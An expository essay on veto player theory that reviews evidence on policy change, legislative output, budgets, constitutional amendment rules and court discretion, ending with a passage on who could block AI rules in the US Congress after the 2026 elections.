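Drift moves an outcome closer to what one player wants and further from what another wants, at least while the outcome stays in the core. Other changes make a policy worse for everyone. A safety standard may refer to equipment that nobody makes any more, or a benefits system may run on software that keeps failing. In *Policy Decay and Political Competition*, Callander and Martin (2025) use "policy decay" to describe how technological, social and economic change makes old policies fit the world less well.

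Suppose the outcome in the example is still 50, but the law has become obsolete, which is as bad for each player as another 4 units of distance. Any new law would fix this. For the player at 60, the current law is now as bad as an outcome 14 units from what he wants, so he accepts any new law that produces an outcome between 46 and 74. The player at 40 accepts anything between 26 and 54. They can therefore agree on anything from 46 to 54, although 50 is in the core and no change was possible before.

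If the player at 40 makes the proposal, he will choose 46. After another round of decay he can get 42, and after a third he can get 40. None of these steps requires a crisis. Each time, the player at 60 accepts a policy further from his own position in return for a law that works, and the player at 40 benefits because he controls the proposal.

In a 2024 draft of the paper, Callander and Martin concluded that decay produces frequent policy change, contrary to the usual prediction of gridlock. They also found that the majority party does not always have the advantage, even though it makes the proposals. If the minority expects obstruction to help it at the next election, it can obstruct repairs that it would otherwise welcome. The majority then has to offer more to get a deal, or leave the failing law in place.

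Decay also limits how long vetoes can protect the first agreement after a shock. If the agreement keeps working well, its supporters can preserve it by rejecting every alternative. If it deteriorates, they will need a new law as much as anyone, and whoever has the right to propose one can demand concessions in return.

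## What studies of legislation show

Veto player theory predicts that governments whose veto players are far apart on policy will pass fewer important laws than governments whose veto players agree. Researchers have looked for this pattern in the laws and budgets of Western Europe and in the record of the US Congress. They have found it for some kinds of government but not for others, and they disagree in part about which parties really hold a veto.

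### Seventy-five labour laws

Tsebelis (1999), in *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies*, tested the prediction on laws and decrees about working time and working conditions in 15 West European countries between 1981 and 1991. He identified 75 significant laws from an encyclopaedia of labour law and a database of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards.

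He left out minor laws because a government that cannot agree on major ones may still pass many minor ones. He measured disagreement by ideological range, the distance on a left-right scale between the two veto players furthest apart. On a single scale, any change those two accept is also acceptable to the players between them, so the number of veto players does not affect the prediction.

Tsebelis could rarely say where the status quo was. A new law on workers' health might change safety standards, accident compensation and maternity leave, each of which had its own older law. He therefore predicted only what should happen on average. The further apart the veto players are, the more likely the status quo is to lie between them, where no change suits them all.

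Tsebelis found that governments with a wider ideological range passed fewer significant laws, even after he allowed for how long each government lasted and how far its position was from its predecessor's. A year later he added that the relationship was stronger for minimal winning cabinets, which would lose their majority if any one party left. Angelova, Bäck and colleagues (2017) point out in *Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe* that it was statistically significant only for these cabinets. The estimates for minority governments and for oversized coalitions, which include more parties than they need for a majority, went in the same direction, but the data contained few such governments.

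### Thousands of reforms

Angelova and colleagues repeated the test with far more data, about 5,600 reform measures in social, labour, economic and tax policy from 13 West European countries between the mid-1980s and the mid-2000s. Research assistants read more than 1,000 country reports, most from the Economist Intelligence Unit, a business research company. They recorded a measure only if the report named the policy instrument the government had changed. For example, they counted a new qualification period for unemployment benefit, but not a statement that a government had "started to fight" unemployment.

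Angelova and colleagues found that the average government introduced 17.7 reform measures a year. Across all types of government, ideological range made practically no difference to that number. When they allowed the effect to differ by type, they found one in minimal winning cabinets, where the predicted number of reform measures fell from about 21 a year at the narrowest range to 14 at the widest.

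The table gives their estimates from the model that separates the types. "Far" and "close" stand for the 95th and 5th percentiles.

| Comparison | Difference in reforms per year |
|---|---|
| Economy shrank during the year | +3.4 |
| Unemployment above 11.6% | +3.3 |
| Government far from its predecessors' position, not close | +4.4 |
| Parties far apart, not close: minimal winning cabinets | −5.6 |
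| Parties far apart, not close: all other cabinets | no clear effect |

Angelova and colleagues describe the drop of 5.6 reforms as 32% of the average for all governments. It is closer to a quarter of the 21 reforms of a united minimal winning cabinet. The effect is large but explains little of the overall variation. Allowing the effect of range to differ in minimal winning cabinets raised the model's measure of fit only from 0.30 to 0.31.

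Recessions and changes of government mattered more widely. In a model without the political variables, governments introduced about 26% more reforms in years when the economy shrank. This is consistent with the idea that a shock that hurts every veto player can make agreement easier, but Angelova and colleagues did not examine whether the effect was larger for divided coalitions than for united ones. The effect of distance from earlier governments is also compatible with veto player theory, because veto players who are all far from the status quo in the same direction have a larger winset. For this reason, the researchers warned against concluding from their results that rival explanations are better.

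Two features of the study limit how well it tests the theory. It compared governments within the same country to keep lasting national differences from distorting the results, so it doesn't directly test Tsebelis's claim that policy is more stable in Italy than in Britain. It also counted every measure once, whatever its size. The winset limits how far policy can move, but a coalition that passes a dozen small adjustments would look productive in this count.

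### Do surplus parties have a veto?

The failure to find an effect in oversized coalitions may mean that the theory is wrong about them, or that researchers have counted the wrong veto players. Suppose party A stands at 50 on a left–right scale, B at 60 and C at 90. All three govern together, although A and B have a majority without C. The range between veto players is 40 if C has a veto and 10 if it doesn't. If C has no veto, a researcher who counts it as a veto player will predict deadlock in a government that can act quite freely.

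Tsebelis counted every governing party as a veto player, as he did in Italy, reasoning that even a partner whose votes the government doesn't need can threaten to resign. The political scientist Kaare Strøm questioned this in 2000, arguing that the threat works only if the other parties believe it. A small party with extreme views has few other governments to join. If it leaves, it loses its ministries and its influence over policy, while its former partners keep their majority.

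Tsebelis had two replies to the objection that a coalition partner whose votes are not needed can be outvoted. The larger parties must have had some political reason for inviting that partner, and they still have the same reason not to override it. Coalition agreements also usually rule out outvoting a member, so doing it would end the coalition. Ganghof and Schulze (2015), in *Vetospieler und Institutionen*, accepted the second point but concluded from it that the veto lasts only as long as the agreement does. The theory takes the agreement as given, so it leaves out the bargaining power that a party gains from having other possible coalitions.

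In 2000 Tsebelis conceded that a governing party is not a veto player on a policy if its votes are not needed and it dislikes the policy but does not want to cause a crisis over it. This is sensible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because researchers now have to know how strongly each surplus party felt about each law.

### Do opposition parties have one?

Minority governments pose the reverse problem. Ganghof stressed in *Understanding Democratic Inclusiveness* that a minority cabinet may include very few parties but still has to assemble a majority in the legislature to change the status quo.

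Tsebelis answered that minority governments usually stand in the centre and control the agenda, so they can choose their allies. Suppose a minority government stands at 50 on a policy scale, with opposition parties at 30 and 70, and needs the votes of only one of them. If the status quo is 60, the party at 30 will support a move to 50. If the status quo is 40, the party at 70 will support it. The government gets its preferred policy in both cases, and neither opposition party has a veto, because the government can turn to the other.

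This argument applies only when a single governing party holds a central position and firmly controls proposals. Ganghof and Schulze noted that it leaves open how to treat minority coalitions, or governments whose control of the agenda is weak or unclear. Luigi Curini and Francesco Zucchini instead counted the opposition parties that supported a minority cabinet as veto players, and their model then performed considerably better. Bräuninger and Debus (2010), in *The Sources of Bipartisan Politics in Parliamentary Democracies*, found that government and opposition members jointly sponsor a considerable share of bills, including successful ones, in virtually all parliamentary systems.

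### Why a party may refuse an improvement

In Tsebelis's model, a party accepts any proposal that it prefers to the status quo, even if its rivals gain far more. Real parties also want votes and office. Ganghof and Thomas Bräuninger argued that an opposition party may therefore reject a policy it prefers to the status quo. The government may take the credit for a proposal close to what the party always wanted, and the party's voters may punish it for compromising on one that is further away.

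One way to include this is to subtract a political cost *c* from the gain. A party with ideal point *a* then accepts *x* in place of the status quo *q* only when

|*x* − *a*| < |*q* − *a*| − *c*

In the example above, with the status quo at 60, the party at 30 gains 10 units from a move to 50. If helping the government harms the party by the equivalent of 12 units, it will insist on a policy below 48. If the harm is equivalent to 30 units or more, it will refuse every proposal, even one at its own ideal point. The winset shrinks although nobody's views on policy have changed, and the government loses some of the advantage of making the proposal.

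An opposition party that expects to do well in a new election can also demand concessions from a minority government in return for keeping it in office. Other parties can observe that party's policy position more easily than its electoral calculations, so they may not know whether its threat to bring down the government is serious.

Tsebelis thought that politicians care about more than policy, but he left their other motives out of the model for the same reason he excluded side payments. An analyst who can choose the added cost *c* after seeing the result can explain any refusal. Including *c* therefore improves a test only if the analyst has independent evidence for it, such as polls showing that an election would favour the opposition.

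### Finding the status quo

Angelova and colleagues had no direct measure of existing policy, so they estimated it from the positions of earlier governments. If *G* is a government's position, averaged over its parties according to their seats, their estimate of the status quo facing a government that took office in year *t* is

(*G*ₜ₋₁ + *G*ₜ₋₂ + *G*ₜ₋₃ + *G*ₜ₋₄)/4

This assumes that each government moved policy towards its own position. Veto player theory predicts that divided governments often could not. If so, the real status quo may be much older than the last four years, and the error would be greatest in the countries where vetoes matter most.

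The status quo can also drift. Jahn (2013), in *The Veto Player Approach in Macro-Comparative Politics*, called this a flaw in veto player analysis, but his work concentrated on another weakness, the indices that researchers use to measure vetoes. Some, like the one Ganghof criticised, only count veto points. Ideological range takes preferences into account, but Jahn described it as only a proxy for the winset.

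The positions of institutions are also uncertain. Some researchers place the German Bundesrat on a left–right scale by treating its members as representatives of their parties. Others assume that the state governments form shifting majorities regardless of party. Under that assumption, the Bundesrat has no party position, so the measured range depends on the position the researcher assigns to it.

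### Budgets

Budgets avoid some of these difficulties because last year's figures are a reasonable measure of present policy. They also allow a test between two theories of coalition government, which Blais, Kim and Foucault (2010) compare. If each minister wants a larger budget and has to accept the others' demands, coalitions should spend more. If instead each party can veto the general direction of policy, coalitions should change spending less.

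Tsebelis and Eric Chang examined the budgets of 19 rich democracies between 1973 and 1990. They found that governments changed the budget less when their veto players were further apart. Bräuninger found a similar result for total spending over about 30 years.

In a study of German budgets, Bawn sorted spending items into those the Social Democrats favoured and those the Christian Democrats favoured. When the Social Democrats joined a coalition with the Christian Democrats in 1966, spending on the Social Democrats' items rose significantly. In 1969 they took over the leadership of the government, with the Free Democrats as their partner, but spending on their items stayed constant. Bawn's explanation was that the Free Democrats wanted less spending and could block an increase.

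Research on deficits supports the prediction that many veto players produce stability over the prediction that they produce overspending. Robert Franzese found that rich countries with many veto players tended to keep their existing fiscal patterns. Italy had high debt and continued to run high deficits, while Switzerland had low debt and low deficits. Countries with single-party governments could change course in either direction. Daniel Treisman found something similar for inflation in 87 countries during the 1970s and 1980s. Federal systems, which tend to have many veto players, were associated with persistently low inflation in developed countries and persistently high inflation in developing ones. Tsebelis regarded both studies as decisive tests, because a theory in which many vetoes cause overspending cannot explain Switzerland's low deficits.

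Mark Hallerberg and Scott Basinger found a similar pattern in tax reform. They studied cuts in business taxes and in the top rate of income tax between 1986 and 1990. Countries with single-party governments made more decisive cuts, whether the party was on the left or the right.

Breunig's study of budgets in Denmark, Germany, Britain and the United States from 1964 to 1999 is less favourable to the theory. It found only marginal support for explanations based on preferences. Shifts in politicians' attention better explained why budget items grew or shrank, and institutional obstacles in budget-making amplified those shifts. Such obstacles may therefore produce long periods of little change followed by large adjustments, much as a large shock can break a deadlock that small ones cannot. If so, the average yearly change is an incomplete measure of stability.

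### Treaties, labour markets and welfare bills

Later tests on legislation have had mixed results. Michael Becher studied labour market reforms in 20 rich democracies from 1973 to 2000 and found that veto players limited what ministers could achieve with their power to propose. Richard Conley and Marija Bekafigo, by contrast, found only a marginally negative relationship between ideological range and the number of significant bills that Irish governments introduced between 1949 and 2000.

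Bernhard Boockmann found no support for the theory in the decisions of 17 industrialised democracies on whether to ratify 52 ILO conventions. This may be because ratification is a poor measure of policy change. A country whose laws already meet a convention's standards can ratify it without changing them, so even a divided government might have little reason to object. But this explanation would need its own test, because ratification also makes those laws harder to change later, and a cautious veto player might well care about that.

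Findings also depend on which part of the legislative process researchers study. Däubler's *Veto Players and Welfare State Change* examines how long bills on pensions, unemployment benefits and other social entitlements took to pass in Belgium, Germany and Britain between the late 1980s and the early 2000s. Bills from the governing parties' members of parliament took longer when more parties were in government and when those parties were further apart. A hostile upper chamber also delayed these bills if its approval was compulsory. None of these factors affected bills from the cabinet.

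Cabinet bills succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 25% for bills from members of the governing parties. Däubler explained that ministers settle their disagreements before a bill reaches parliament and take likely opposition in the upper chamber into account when they draft it. A party can thus use its veto in a private meeting, and the bill it blocks never appears in the records of parliament. Researchers who study only delays in parliament would miss that veto and might conclude that the coalition partners agreed.

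### Divided government in the United States

In the United States, the main test is whether Congress passes fewer important laws under divided government, when the president's party does not control both chambers. Mayhew found that it does not, and Tsebelis attributed this to the filibuster.

In his 1991 book, *Divided We Govern*, Mayhew combined two lists of laws. He compiled the first from the year-end reports in which the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* described the main achievements of Congress. He compiled the second from later histories of each policy area, which he used to find laws that had proved important.

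Howell, Adler and colleagues (2000), in *Divided Government and the Legislative Productivity of Congress, 1945-94*, separated the lists again. They also corrected for long-run changes in the number of laws, which can make a simple comparison misleading. Divided government reduced the number of landmark laws on the newspapers' list by about 30%, but laws that only historians had singled out became more common. These two patterns cancelled out when Mayhew combined the lists.

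Howell and colleagues considered the newspapers' list the better guide to the politics of the time. Their conclusion depends on this choice, because the historians' list supports the opposite one. Journalists may have expected more of unified governments and described their laws more generously, but historians may have been biased too, for example toward laws whose effects later grew.

They then sorted all 17,663 public laws of the period into four levels of importance. Divided government reduced the number of landmark laws, made no substantial difference to the number of important laws that were not landmarks, and increased the number of trivial ones. This is close to what the theory predicts for a small winset. A count of all laws could therefore hide the effect of a veto, or even appear to reverse it.

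Howell and colleagues' finding that divided government makes a difference weakens part of Tsebelis's reply to Mayhew, which explained why it makes none. Tsebelis and Howell and colleagues can still both be partly right, because the filibuster may narrow the gap between unified and divided government without closing it. An average that starts in 1945 doesn't show how large the gap has been since the Senate adopted the three-fifths rule in 1975. *Party Polarization and Legislative Gridlock* (Jones 2001) examined major proposals between 1975 and 1998, including those that failed. Jones concluded that parties affect gridlock, but in a more complex way than a comparison of divided and unified government suggests.

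Events after Tsebelis wrote provided a rough test of his explanation. In 2009 and 2010 the Democrats held the presidency and both chambers, and for a short time they had enough senators to end any filibuster. Brookings' *Polarized We Govern?* (2016) cites the political scientist Norman Ornstein's judgement that this Congress achieved at least as much as the one that passed Lyndon Johnson's Great Society programme in the 1960s. Some of its laws passed without any Republican votes. Tsebelis would expect a surge of legislation when the minority loses its veto. But the country was also recovering from a financial crisis, and the European data suggest that governments pass more reforms in a recession whatever their veto players want.

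Ansolabehere, Palmer and Schneer (2018), in *Divided government and significant legislation*, extended the comparison to 1789–2010. According to the Niskanen Center's *Are divided governments the cause of delays and shutdowns?*, Schneer concluded that divided government reduces the number of landmark laws, but only by a few in each term. Output also differed greatly between periods and presidencies for reasons unrelated to party control. In the same discussion, Patricia Kirkland reported that divided government makes late budgets more likely in American states, although some states are late almost every year and others finish on time even when failure would be disastrous.

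Legislators may also adapt to a veto before they write a bill. *Governing through Gridlock*, a study of bills in US state legislatures over 117 years, found that members turn to less contentious subjects when divided government makes gridlock more likely. Like the cabinets in Däubler's study, they avoid proposals that would fail. The share of bills that pass may then stay high while the legislature stops attempting large changes, so success rates alone will underestimate how much the vetoes prevent.

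## Rigid constitutions and what gives way when rules cannot be changed

Amending a constitution usually requires agreement from more veto players, or larger majorities, than passing a law. Veto player theory therefore predicts that countries with stricter amendment rules will amend their constitutions less often. In 1890 the American political scientist John Burgess called the amending clause the most important part of a constitution, and most scholars agreed until they had enough data to test his claim.

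### Do amendment rules matter?

Ginsburg and Melton (2015), in *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?*, examined 790 past and present constitutions. No feature of the amendment procedure had a statistically significant effect on how often countries amended their constitutions. Some effects even ran opposite to what would be expected, such as constitutions that required larger majorities tending to be amended slightly more often. The best predictor was how often a country had amended its previous constitution. Ginsburg and Melton took this as evidence of an "amendment culture", meaning shared attitudes about whether amendment is desirable. Some other scholars concluded that the written rules were hardly worth measuring.

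Constitution makers can protect a text by requiring several bodies to approve an amendment or by requiring a large majority within one body, and they often use one method in place of the other. Among the democracies in Tsebelis (2021), *Constitutional Rigidity Matters*, 89% of those that need only one body's approval require a majority of at least two thirds, compared with 52% of those that need approval from three bodies. An index based only on majority size would therefore make many countries with several approving bodies seem flexible.

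Tsebelis built an index of constitutional rigidity that adds up the majorities that elected bodies must reach to amend a constitution. Greece scores 1.10, because one parliament has to approve an amendment by three fifths (0.6) and the next parliament, after an election, by a simple majority (0.5). A required referendum adds 0.5. If two chambers must agree, the score rises with the difference between their party compositions, which takes Germany from 0.67 to 0.85. Minor hurdles, such as a compulsory delay, add 0.01. Across 94 democracies, the index ranged from 0.5 to 1.51 and averaged 0.88.

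The index measures rules but not preferences, so it can't detect absorption. A referendum adds 0.5 even if the voters' preferences lie between those of the two chambers and they would accept anything both chambers accept. An alternative procedure subtracts only 0.01, however much easier it makes a particular proposal to pass. Italy, for example, allows amendment either by two thirds of both chambers or by simple majorities and a referendum. In 2016 Prime Minister Matteo Renzi chose the referendum for his proposal to reduce the Senate's powers because he could not have won over two thirds of the senators, but voters rejected it.

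### What flexibility allows

A flexible constitution allows amendments, but politicians may not want any. Suppose two countries have identical legislatures, but one requires a three-fifths majority to amend its constitution and the other requires three quarters. As with the seven legislators in a line, the lower threshold produces a smaller core, which lies inside the larger one. A provision inside the larger core but outside the smaller one can change only in the three-fifths country. A provision outside both cores can change in either country, but it can move further under the three-fifths rule.

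*An Institutional Approach to Constitutional Rigidity* concludes that flexibility is necessary but not sufficient for significant amendments. Rigid constitutions should all have low amendment rates, while flexible ones may have high or low rates. Rigidity should therefore reduce both the average rate and the variance in rates between countries.

Tsebelis (2025), in *Constitutional Rigidity and Amendment Rate*, tested these predictions on 103 democracies. He calculated the share of democratic years in which each country amended its constitution. He also asked experts to rate the amendments, and his team rated them for countries where no expert replied. A "fundamental" amendment transformed at least one area of the constitution, while a "significant" one changed something important without transforming it.

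The table gives his estimates of how the index affects the average rate and the logarithm of the variance. The last two columns apply these estimates to a constitution with a score of 0.88 and to the same constitution with a compulsory referendum added.

| Amendments counted | Effect on average rate | Effect on log variance | Amending years per century at 0.88 | At 1.38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | −0.298 | −0.910 (not significant) | 26 | 11 |
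| Significant and fundamental | −0.152 | −2.016 | 12 | 4 |
| Fundamental only | −0.057 | −5.616 | 4 | 1 |

The effect on the average rate looks smaller for important amendments only because they are rare. In proportion it is larger: the referendum goes with a fall of 58% in the rate of all amendments and 73% in the rate of fundamental ones. (For fundamental amendments, the book prints a p-value of 1, which would mean no evidence of any effect, beside a chi-square statistic of 80.64. This must be a misprint, since a statistic that large implies a p-value of practically zero.)

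These results support Burgess, with some qualifications. In the 94-country sample, rigidity alone accounted for only about 11% of the variation in amendment rates. When Tsebelis applied a stricter definition of democracy, which left 83 countries, rigidity no longer had a statistically significant effect on the average rate of fundamental amendments.

The results for variance are weaker evidence than they seem. An amendment rate can't fall below zero, so countries that rarely amend their constitutions are bound to have similar rates. Suppose every country with a given score had the same chance of an amendment each year, and only luck made their rates differ. Adding the referendum would then reduce the variance by 50% for all amendments, 60% for significant and fundamental ones together, and 73% for fundamental ones, because the averages fall. The estimates in the table imply reductions of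 37%, 64% and 94%. Only the reduction for fundamental amendments is clearly larger than the fall in the average alone would produce.

### Rules or culture

Tsebelis had several explanations for why Ginsburg and Melton found that constitutional rigidity had no effect on the amendment rate. The most convincing is that their data included dictatorships, which can ignore their own amendment rules. He also objected that they counted trivial and fundamental amendments alike, but this can't explain much of the disagreement, because he found an effect on the average amendment rate even when he did the same.

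Tsebelis's other main objection is to measuring culture by the amendment rate under a country's previous constitution. If a country keeps its amendment rules when it replaces its constitution, similar amendment rates before and after may reflect the rules rather than the culture. Tsebelis found that in most democracies that replaced their constitutions, the new constitution was as rigid as the old one. He also created artificial data in which the rules had an effect. When he added the previous amendment rate to the analysis, most of the rules appeared to have no effect or the wrong one. The simulation shows that the method can hide a real effect, but not that it did so in Ginsburg and Melton's data.

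Later research is consistent with both explanations. Tarabar and Young, in *What Constitutes a Constitutional Amendment Culture?*, studied up to 128 constitutional episodes in 54 countries, using survey-based measures of national culture. More individualistic countries, and those more comfortable with uncertainty, amended their constitutions more often. Once the study controlled for these attitudes, a country's previous amendment rate no longer reliably predicted amendment. Blake, Cozza and colleagues, in *Social Capital, Institutional Rules, and Constitutional Amendment Rates*, found that rigidity reduces amendments but that civic activism, group membership and political trust can offset this effect. Tsebelis replied that the result for activism depended heavily on one indicator, signing petitions, and that some other indicators of social capital gave the opposite result.

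None of these comparisons fully separates rules from culture, because countries choose their own rules. Politicians who value continuity may write a strict amending clause, but they would rarely have amended the constitution under a lenient one either. The evidence makes it likely that amendment rules matter in democracies, but they are one influence among several.

### What courts can do inside the core

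People who cannot change a rule may still get around its effects. Tsebelis predicted that in countries with many veto players, coalition governments would be shorter-lived under parliamentary systems and regimes would break down more often under presidential ones. He also predicted that courts and officials in these countries would have more freedom to make policy.

Suppose two veto players want policies of 40 and 60, and a court has to decide what a vague law requires. The judges can choose any figure in the core, which runs from 40 to 60, because the players cannot agree on a law to overturn the ruling. The court can even move from 45 to 55 in a later case, and the legislature cannot respond. Judges who would prefer 30 do best to choose 40, because both players would gain from a new law that replaced 30 with a higher figure.

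A court has more discretion if it bases its ruling on the constitution. Suppose an amendment also needs the consent of a third player, who wants 25. The judges can choose 30, because the player at 25 would veto any amendment that raised it. The core still runs from 40 to 60 for ordinary laws, but it runs from 25 to 60 for the constitution. A rigid constitution therefore protects the judges' interpretation as well as the text.

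*Changing the Rules* (Tsebelis, 2025) discusses two US Supreme Court rulings, one based on a statute and the other on the constitution. Lilly Ledbetter, a supervisor at the tyre company Goodyear, sued it for paying her less than her male colleagues. The court ruled that she had sued too late, because the law gave her 180 days from the first discriminatory pay cheque. After Barack Obama became president, Congress passed a law that restarts the 180 days with every unequal pay cheque. In the model's terms, the election had moved the core away from the court's ruling. Congress can't overturn the court's decision on presidential immunity by passing a law, because the judges based it on the constitution.

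*Constitutional Rigidity and Judicial Independence* tests the prediction in 30 democracies, using constitutional cases from 2003. It counts how often the highest court struck down a measure of the government then in office, as a share of the measures it upheld or struck down. Measures of past governments don't count, because a court that strikes one down may be helping the current government. A compulsory referendum in the amendment procedure is associated with an increase of about 23 percentage points in this share (p = 0.038). The theory also predicts more variance under rigid constitutions, since a court with more freedom may or may not use it, but the data did not show this clearly.

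The sample is small and covers a single year. The scores range from 0% in Israel and India to 100% in Italy, Canada and Romania, which suggests some of them may rest on very few rulings. Single-country studies are useful because they hold the legal tradition constant. Between 1956 and 1992, Italy's Constitutional Court challenged laws more often when amending the constitution would have required more parties to agree. Mexico's Supreme Court became more likely to strike down a sitting government's laws after the long-ruling PRI lost the presidency in 2000 and power became more divided.

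A court that strikes down a small share of laws may still be strong. The government may have avoided proposals that the judges would reject, much as cabinets anticipate a hostile upper chamber. The share may also be low because the judges agree with the government or fear it.

A court's freedom inside the core has another limit, because politicians who cannot overturn a ruling may be able to change the court. Versteeg (2026), in *Judicial Independence and Court Curbing*, lists three common methods: taking subjects out of a court's jurisdiction, changing how judges are appointed, and enlarging the court. If a government can do any of these by ordinary law, a strict amending clause gives its opponents much less protection than the index implies. Even normal appointments can change a court's rulings without a constitutional amendment. In 2022, after presidents had appointed new judges, the US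 Supreme Court withdrew the constitutional right to abortion that it had recognised in 1973.

Officials can also use the core. If a law leaves an agency to define a safe level of pollution, the agency can choose any level that the veto players will not jointly reject. But the effect of vetoes on officials is less clear than their effect on courts, because legislators who expect to lose control of an agency can write detailed instructions before they create it, and the same vetoes then protect those instructions. An agency with an old, vague mandate may gain freedom as veto players move apart, while a new agency may begin with very little.

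### Do blocked governments and regimes fall?

In a parliamentary system, a coalition that cannot agree on a response to a crisis can break up. The parties may then form a new government with different veto players, as the French Socialists did when they parted with the Communists in 1984. Tsebelis therefore expected coalitions whose members are ideologically far apart to be short-lived. Paul Warwick's *Government Survival in Parliamentary Democracies* (1994) supports this. Warwick found that such coalitions fell sooner, and that the number of parties in parliament mattered much less once he took ideological diversity into account.

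Policy can stay deadlocked even when governments fall often. Post-war Italy changed governments frequently, but many of the same parties returned each time and could again veto changes.

A president and a congress usually serve fixed terms, so they can't resolve a deadlock by forming a new coalition. Tsebelis suggested that a president or an army might then act outside the constitution. His argument resembles Linz's explanation of the collapse of Chilean democracy, but Tsebelis blamed blocked change rather than the presidential system itself.

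José Antonio Cheibub's *Presidentialism, Parliamentarism, and Democracy* (2007) gives reason to doubt this prediction. Cheibub confirmed that presidential democracies have broken down more often than parliamentary ones since the Second World War. But democracy was no more likely to collapse when the president's party lacked a majority in congress. Nor was it more likely to do so under deadlock, when the president could not get bills through congress and congress could not override a veto. He attributed the difference to the legacy of military rule. Countries emerging from it more often had presidential constitutions, and democracy was fragile there whatever constitution they adopted.

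Cheibub identified deadlock mainly from the distribution of seats. A president without a majority may face a congress that wants nearly the same policies, so his study is not an exact test of Tsebelis's model. Still, if blocked change regularly brought down presidential regimes, his data would probably show some sign of it. There is much better evidence that vetoes shorten the lives of coalitions than that they destroy democracies.

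### How long constitutions last

If people cannot amend a constitution, they may replace it. Burgess thought that a bad amending clause would lead a state to alternate between stagnation and revolution. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton tested a similar idea in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009). Tsebelis reports their finding that constitutions generally last longer if they are easier to amend, but that very flexible ones tend not to last as long. Life expectancy was highest at 0.54 on their flexibility scale, India's score.

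Tsebelis doubted that this result isolates the effect of amendment rules. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton measured flexibility by a predicted amendment rate, calculated from the rules and other factors such as ethnic divisions and economic development. They also included dictatorships, whose rulers may replace a constitution for reasons unrelated to how hard it is to amend. Tsebelis suspected that in democracies more flexible constitutions always last longer, as Burgess believed.

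Tsebelis's own data cannot settle the matter, because they cover only constitutions in force in 2013. Among those more than a century old, the United States, Canada and Austria score above 1.1 on his index, while the Netherlands, Belgium, Luxembourg, Norway, New Zealand and Britain score below 0.9. Tsebelis thought this slightly favoured Burgess. But a score just below 0.9 is close to average, and a list of surviving constitutions cannot show how many equally flexible ones failed. The three rigid constitutions on the list also show that strict amendment rules do not make early replacement inevitable.

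The content of a constitution also affects the pressure to amend it. In earlier work, Tsebelis found that countries with longer constitutions amend them more often than the strictness of their rules would suggest. One plausible reason is that constitutions with detailed provisions on taxes or government agencies contain more that can become outdated, which gives more people a reason to seek changes. Tsebelis warned that the study's measures of rigidity were crude and that the index might alter the result.

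### Reinterpretation, bypass and replacement

Tsebelis distinguished three levels of change. Legislators can pass laws and courts can interpret texts without changing the constitution. If that is not enough, politicians can try to amend the constitution, and if that fails, they can try to replace it. Each step is normally harder than the one before, so when an amendment is blocked, people often go back to laws and courts before they consider a new constitution.

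Supporters of women's rights in the United States first introduced an Equal Rights Amendment in 1923. Both chambers of Congress had passed it by 1972, but too few states ratified it. Its supporters could still pursue some of its aims through ordinary laws, such as the Lilly Ledbetter Fair Pay Act, which Congress passed after Ledbetter lost her pay discrimination case. Members of Congress have introduced almost 12,000 unsuccessful amendment proposals, and some scholars think many of these were meant only to advertise a position.

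Courts can change a great deal by reinterpreting a constitution, without the consent of the veto players who must approve amendments. During the 1930s the Supreme Court first rejected Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal legislation and then accepted it. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman regards this shift as equivalent to a constitutional amendment. Tsebelis disagrees, because the court can reverse its own interpretation, as it did with abortion. A change won in court avoids the amendment procedure but lasts only as long as later judges support it.

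A precise rule leaves judges less to interpret than a vague one, but they can still set it aside. Limits on how long a president can serve are among the most precise rules in a constitution, yet courts in Honduras and Bolivia set them aside on the ground that they violated human rights. The Honduran constitution had expressly forbidden any amendment of its limit. In Bolivia, voters had refused to remove the limit in a referendum only a year before the court did so in 2017. In both countries the formal veto worked against an amendment, but it could not stop a court that was willing to side with the president.

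Colombia's Constitutional Court, by contrast, blocked President Álvaro Uribe's attempt to win a third consecutive term, although he was very popular. It had earlier allowed an amendment that let him serve a second. These cases suggest that a veto over amendments protects a rule only if the court that interprets the rule is independent of the people who want to escape it.

Leaders can also bypass the required procedure. In 1962 Charles de Gaulle held a referendum on electing the French president directly, without following the steps that the constitution prescribed for such a change. Most constitutional scholars in France considered this illegal, but after voters approved the change, the critics accepted that the vote had cured the fault. President Manuel Zelaya of Honduras tried something similar in 2009, when he planned a consultative referendum on holding a constitutional convention. The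 Supreme Court ordered him to stop, and when he carried on, the army arrested him and flew him to Costa Rica. De Gaulle's example suggests that a bypass can succeed if the public supports it and nobody with the power to stop it does so.

Replacing a constitution removes the old veto players but usually creates new ones. Chile still has the constitution it inherited from Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship, though it has been heavily amended. After an attempt to revise it failed in 2017, the main parties eventually agreed to write a new one, using a procedure that the existing constitution did not contain. That procedure gave voters the final decision. They rejected one draft in 2022 and a very different one in 2023, so the existing constitution remained in force even though most of them had voted to replace it.

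## Who could block collective decisions when transformative AI arrives

No single body makes the rules for AI, so the list of veto players depends on the decision. A US federal law and a California law require consent from different actors, while a treaty needs the consent of every state it binds. Developers usually need no political consent to build a more capable AI system.

### Counting votes in Washington

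Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 (NPR, *Democrats win full control of Congress*, 2026), but Donald Trump, a Republican, remains president. Republicans keep both chambers until the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. The Democratic caucus will then hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats (Independent Voter News, *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?*, 2026). Democrats will also have a large House majority.

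The filibuster remains, so most bills still need 60 votes. Nominees and budget measures need only a simple majority (Greene 2026, *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?*). The table assumes that all 100 senators vote and that the Democratic caucus stays united.

| Decision | Senate votes needed | Republican senators needed | House | President |
|---|---|---|---|---|
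| Abolish the filibuster | 51 | none | no role | no role |
| Budget measure | 51 | none | majority | must agree |
| Ordinary law | 60 | 4 | majority | must agree |
| Law passed over a veto | 67 | 11 | two thirds | overruled |
| Treaty | 67 | 11 | no role | must agree |

Democrats could abolish the filibuster without Republican votes, but only if almost all of them wanted to. They need 51 votes because the Republican vice president breaks ties. Four members of the caucus publicly oppose abolition, and two more opponents would be enough to save the rule. Narrower reforms, such as making objectors speak continuously, have more support. Chuck Schumer avoided a question about abolition on the day Senate Democrats elected him leader (Stella, 2026, *Schumer evades question on ending filibuster after being elected Democratic Senate leader*).

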